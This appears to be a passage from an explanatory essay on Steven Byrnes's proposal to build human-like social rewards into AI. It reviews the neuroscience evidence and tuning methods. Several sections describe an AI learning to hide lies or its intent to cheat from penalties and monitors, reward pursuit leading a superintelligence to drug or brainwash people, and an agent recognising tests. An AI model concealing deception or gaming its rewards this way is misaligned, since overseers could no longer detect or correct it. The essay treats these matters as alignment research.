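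An AI's version would leave out the bottom row of the table, for instance by never letting F fall below zero. This might also remove something useful. In the discussion of *Social drives 2* (2025), a reader asked why people punish harmless rule-breaking, such as breaches of fashion. Byrnes answered that punishment begins with ordinary anger at someone who makes your life worse. He added that everyone then learns to read anger at a behaviour as a sign of strong views about it, so people can win approval by getting angry at whatever their friends dislike. If he is right, an AI that can't see anyone as an enemy might follow rules itself but be little inclined to enforce them.

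### How much of this has evidence

Some parts of the proposal rest on established neuroscience, and others are guesses.

| Step | Innate or learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faces, voices and smells | Innate | Nearly all animals treat their own species differently, but the exact circuits are uncertain |
| A common "person" signal | Innate | Inferred, with an unknown location |
| Extending innate reactions to new concepts | Learned | Supported by research on learning in the amygdala |
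| Directing attention and changing learning rates | Innate | Supported in general, but conjecture as a way to read others' feelings |
| Turning others' feelings into reward | Innate | Conjecture |
| Getting approval from the same circuit as sympathy | Learned from the circuit's rewards | Conjecture from everyday experience |

Byrnes calls the first and third steps "rock-solid" and his examples of particular instincts "oversimplified at best". He believes the friend and enemy settings are two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, because the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness this way. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, he acknowledges that, as far as he knows, no one has found these groups.

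Experiments on helping are consistent with the proposal, but they don't test its details. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites a 2015 study in which rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a maze, and a 2014 study in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them. The second result looks like an effect of the friend setting. But Byrnes concedes that a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding without simulating the other rat's feelings. He found no evidence either way on whether rats plan to hurt rats they dislike.

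Brain research on empathy offers similarly indirect evidence. *Unlocking how empathy drives us to help others*, from the European Union's research news service CORDIS, describes work that links helping to activity in the rostral cingulate cortex, which responds to other people's pain. That location fits Byrnes's guess that the predictor of feelings is in the cingulate or the medial prefrontal cortex. Fiske (2009), in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, describes how people first categorise someone as human, and so assume a mind, and only then judge how warm and competent that person is. This order is consistent with a "person" signal having to come on before sympathy can. Neither finding confirms the proposal's most distinctive claim, that the brain stops attending to its own body at that moment.

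Neuroscientists could look for the missing parts by finding an innate face detector in the brainstem and tracing its connections. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would also help, and Byrnes thinks one is possible within years. The preprint of his proposal, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), reached its third version in May and is still subtitled "a sketch".

### Why punishing lies can teach concealment

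In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes compares giving an AI a negative reward for lying with giving it a negative reward for getting caught lying. The first sounds good and the second sounds bad, but they are the same in practice, because a reward function that depends only on visible behaviour can't penalise a lie that nobody has noticed.

Suppose a lie earns the AI 2 points, an honest answer earns nothing, and the programmers subtract 10 points whenever they catch a lie. If they catch a share p of its lies, each lie earns 2 − 10p points on average. When they catch half, that is −3, so the AI learns not to tell that kind of lie. But if it finds lies that people catch only 5% of the time, each one earns +1.5 on average, and training encourages them. If the programmers raise the penalty to 100, lies earn points on average only if people catch fewer than 2% of them.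 The AI then lies less often, but the lies it still tells are the hardest to detect.

Byrnes therefore wants reward functions that also depend on what the AI is thinking. Human social rewards seem to work like this, since people can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody else knows about. An AI version would need a signal inside the network that comes on when the AI is about to say something it believes is false. To find that signal, researchers would need examples in which they know what the AI believes, including lies it would have got away with. They would also have to check that the signal means the same thing in situations unlike those examples.

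The signal would then have to stay reliable during training. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention. A reward based on internal activity might be harder to evade than one based on written text, but it creates the same incentive, because the AI gets more reward if it can deceive people without activating the signal. People's rewards already depend on their thoughts, and people still do something similar when they look away from suffering.

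Byrnes describes another dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If the programmers keep retraining the lie detector on new examples, some labels will eventually be wrong, because the AI will have fooled the people who supply them, and the detector will again learn to recognise only the lies that people catch. If they stop retraining it, the AI's concepts will change as it learns, and the old signal may no longer mean what it used to. He finds both outcomes unacceptable and has no solution.

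Because of these problems, he calls for a new field of reward function design. Its researchers would work out how the brain's reward function leads to compassion and norm-following, and would develop new kinds of reward functions for AI, because he thinks current ideas about what is possible are too narrow. He describes the proposals by AI researchers such as David Silver, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun as cursory and flawed, but gives them credit for having proposals at all.

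Byrnes is writing about future agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. One reader replied that language models need the same field of research, since developers already train them with rewards that another model derives from a written list of principles. The reader added that few people study how different rewards would change a model's values. Another reader questioned his comparison between people, who learn to drive quickly, and self-driving cars, which took years. People start with an evolved visual system, years of experience and roads designed for human drivers, so their speed is little evidence of how good their reward function is.

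### What programmers would have to build

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* divides the work into three parts. The first is to get access to the AI's concepts of human emotions. Programmers could either give the AI emotions of its own and copy the brain's way of labelling them, or let it learn about people from video, then search its network for the concepts and label them by hand. Byrnes leans towards the second method, although the retraining dilemma applies to it. He thinks writing the concepts in advance would hardly work, because an emotion concept consists mostly of its connections to everything else the AI knows.

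The AI must then use these concepts whenever it notices or thinks about a person. Programmers can already build good detectors for faces and speech, which would serve in place of the innate ones. Byrnes would tune them to people, not animals, and expects animals would still be treated well because most people want that. He would also make paying attention to people slightly rewarding, presumably so the AI has less reason to look away.

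Finally, the concepts have to produce reward. Watching videos could be enough for sympathy, but approval requires live conversation with people who can judge the AI. Unlike parents of teenagers, the programmers can choose whose approval counts.

The drawback of that choice is that if the programmers pick someone called Hugh, the AI may learn to do whatever makes him approve, and seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. A man who loves wine tends to admire people who know a lot about it, and then takes pride in learning about it himself. In the same way, an AI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, and take pride in doing so itself.

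Byrnes would use such an AI as an adviser that reads everything, works out how humanity could protect itself from a dangerous superintelligence, and explains the options even if nobody likes them. He expects this plan to fail, but it is his favourite because he thinks the others are worse. He admits that the route from confusion to honesty looks convoluted, and that nobody would have thought of it without the human example.

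No one has built any of this. The plan assumes an AI that learns roughly as the human cortex does, which doesn't exist yet. Byrnes is planning for a scenario in which a research group has built such an AI, found that it is ruthless, and asks him what reward function to write. Until one exists, he can't run the most important experiment, which is to give it these rewards and see what it comes to want.

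### When the AI pursues these rewards too well

Any written reward, including one copied from humans, can lead to disaster if a powerful agent pursues it far enough. Byrnes says that Sympathy Reward alone could lead a superintelligence to strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, and that Approval Reward alone could lead it to brainwash people into adoring it.

He hopes the two would restrain each other. Most people wouldn't force a friend into a life of artificial bliss, even to end the friend's suffering, because they respect the friend's wishes and want to be the kind of person who does. An agent can't maximise such pride by taking over the world. Someone trying to live up to the standards of a fictional hero, for example, couldn't use power to make the hero approve.

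But an AI might satisfy both motives by gradually changing society's norms until people accepted the drips. Byrnes replies that an AI with enough foresight to do this would also notice what it was doing, and its pride could count against that too. He adds that a very weak Sympathy Reward would have no effect and an extremely strong one would overwhelm everything else, so some strength in between should do good without taking over. This doesn't quite follow, because the change from too weak to too strong might be abrupt, or the right strength might shift as the AI becomes more capable. Byrnes calls the right setting an open question.

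A related worry is that virtues such as honesty might not survive great power. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence might know that nobody could catch it. He decides that fear isn't his main motive, since he readily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he's right, even if they will think less of him. He concludes that some virtues can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way. His evidence is mostly his own introspection, and he has never had such power, so it can suggest a mechanism but hardly shows that the mechanism would hold.

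*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether an AI needs human-like drives. On this view, its motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it meets, and could otherwise be quite alien. That would make much of the neuroscience unnecessary. But the essay acknowledges that its argument leaves some standard concerns unresolved, such as the possibility that an AI with long-term goals finds a harmful plan its other principles don't forbid.

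### How much is innate

If Cannell is right that people are born with only a few simple drives, there is less to copy. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* proposes that people constantly simulate one another to get along, and that fulfilling the preferences they simulate often feels good in itself, even with strangers. If so, an AI that became better at simulating people might already have most of what it needs to care about them.

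Byrnes's learning rule suggests that an agent learning from its own rewards will find out that another person's pain doesn't hurt it, and that the distress it feels in response will fade unless something protects it. He also points out that cruelty involves the same fast simulation of another person's feelings.

He gives more direct reasons to think the wish to be admired is innate. Children want admiration from a very early age, often when it brings them no practical benefit. Adults would be more excited to learn that Tom Hanks admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. The wish seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a lot between people, as hunger and sensitivity to pain do. These observations make it less likely that the wish is a purely learned strategy, but they don't identify a circuit that produces it.

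An experiment on empathy is compatible with both sides. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college reports that people came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to their own rewards, and that the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This suggests that learning can change whom people care about. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because in it, good experiences with someone move the setting towards "friend". The experiment doesn't show whether the ability to care about anyone at all is innate.

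### Upbringing, and minds unlike ours

Byrnes argues that raising an AI in a loving family would not be enough to give it human morality, even if much of that morality comes from culture. People have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. A child responds to affection because it has drives that make affection matter, and an AI would need something similar.

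Upbringing still matters, as the severe harm to neglected children in Romanian orphanages shows. Byrnes expects that an AI will need both suitable drives and suitable experience to develop good values. He gives less weight to its "childhood" than to its later life, because an AI that keeps learning will adapt to the world it works in, much as people who move to a distant city as adults often drop their parents' habits. But early training could have lasting effects if the AI soon takes irreversible actions or rewrites its own code. He thinks a loving family would probably be a good environment for an AI with the right instincts, but doubts that it is necessary.

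Even with good instincts and a good upbringing, an AI would differ from every human who has lived. It wouldn't have a human body, it might think much faster, and it could have ten times as many artificial neurons as a brain has room for. Because of these differences, people couldn't rely on their experience with other people to predict its behaviour. Byrnes says the designers therefore need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral feelings. He describes that theory as a textbook nobody has written. He hopes for extra evidence from sandbox tests and looking inside the network, but doubts these would be enough.

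### Written drives with searched strengths

Programmers could combine the two methods by writing the form of the social rewards and using an outer loop to find their strengths in simulation. Hughes and colleagues did this on a very small scale when they tuned the two coefficients of their formula for guilt and envy.

A version of Byrnes's proposal might have five adjustable settings: the strength of sympathy, the strength of approval, how much arousal magnifies them, how quickly the AI comes to see someone as a friend, and how easily the "person" signal turns on. Choosing their values takes little information, so even with noisy test scores, the outer loop would need far fewer rounds to tune them than to find the instincts themselves.

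The programmers would need a fitness function that an AI with too much sympathy would score badly on. They could give each simulated person a list of wishes, some of which conflict with feeling good, and count how many wishes are fulfilled without the AI overriding the others. An AI that drugged everyone to make them feel good would then get a low score. Some simulations should also make the AI much more powerful halfway through, or lead it to believe that nobody is watching.

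It would be a mistake to look only at the highest-scoring setting. Suppose sympathy strengths of 3 to 9 all lead to good behaviour, and at 10 the AI begins to drug people. If 9 scores highest by a small margin, the search will select it, but 6 is safer because it is in the middle of the good range. With only a few settings, the programmers can map where behaviour changes and choose values far from those points.

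As with the reward for smiles, the search can't repair a bad formula, such as one whose "person" signal comes on for cartoon faces but not for people in masks. The best strength of sympathy may also depend on the agent's ability, as the best bonus did for the bird in the worm world. A weak agent can't put the world on heroin drips, so tests with weak agents may favour more sympathy than is safe in a strong one. Testing a strong agent may not solve this, because it may recognise the test.

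Byrnes earlier guessed that each training run would take weeks or months, but the scenario in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that training takes much less computing than most people expect and that developers can repeat it quickly. If that is right, an outer loop could compare many more settings. Other groups could also build such an AI more easily, and Byrnes thinks they would do so within a year or two at most, and quite possibly within months.
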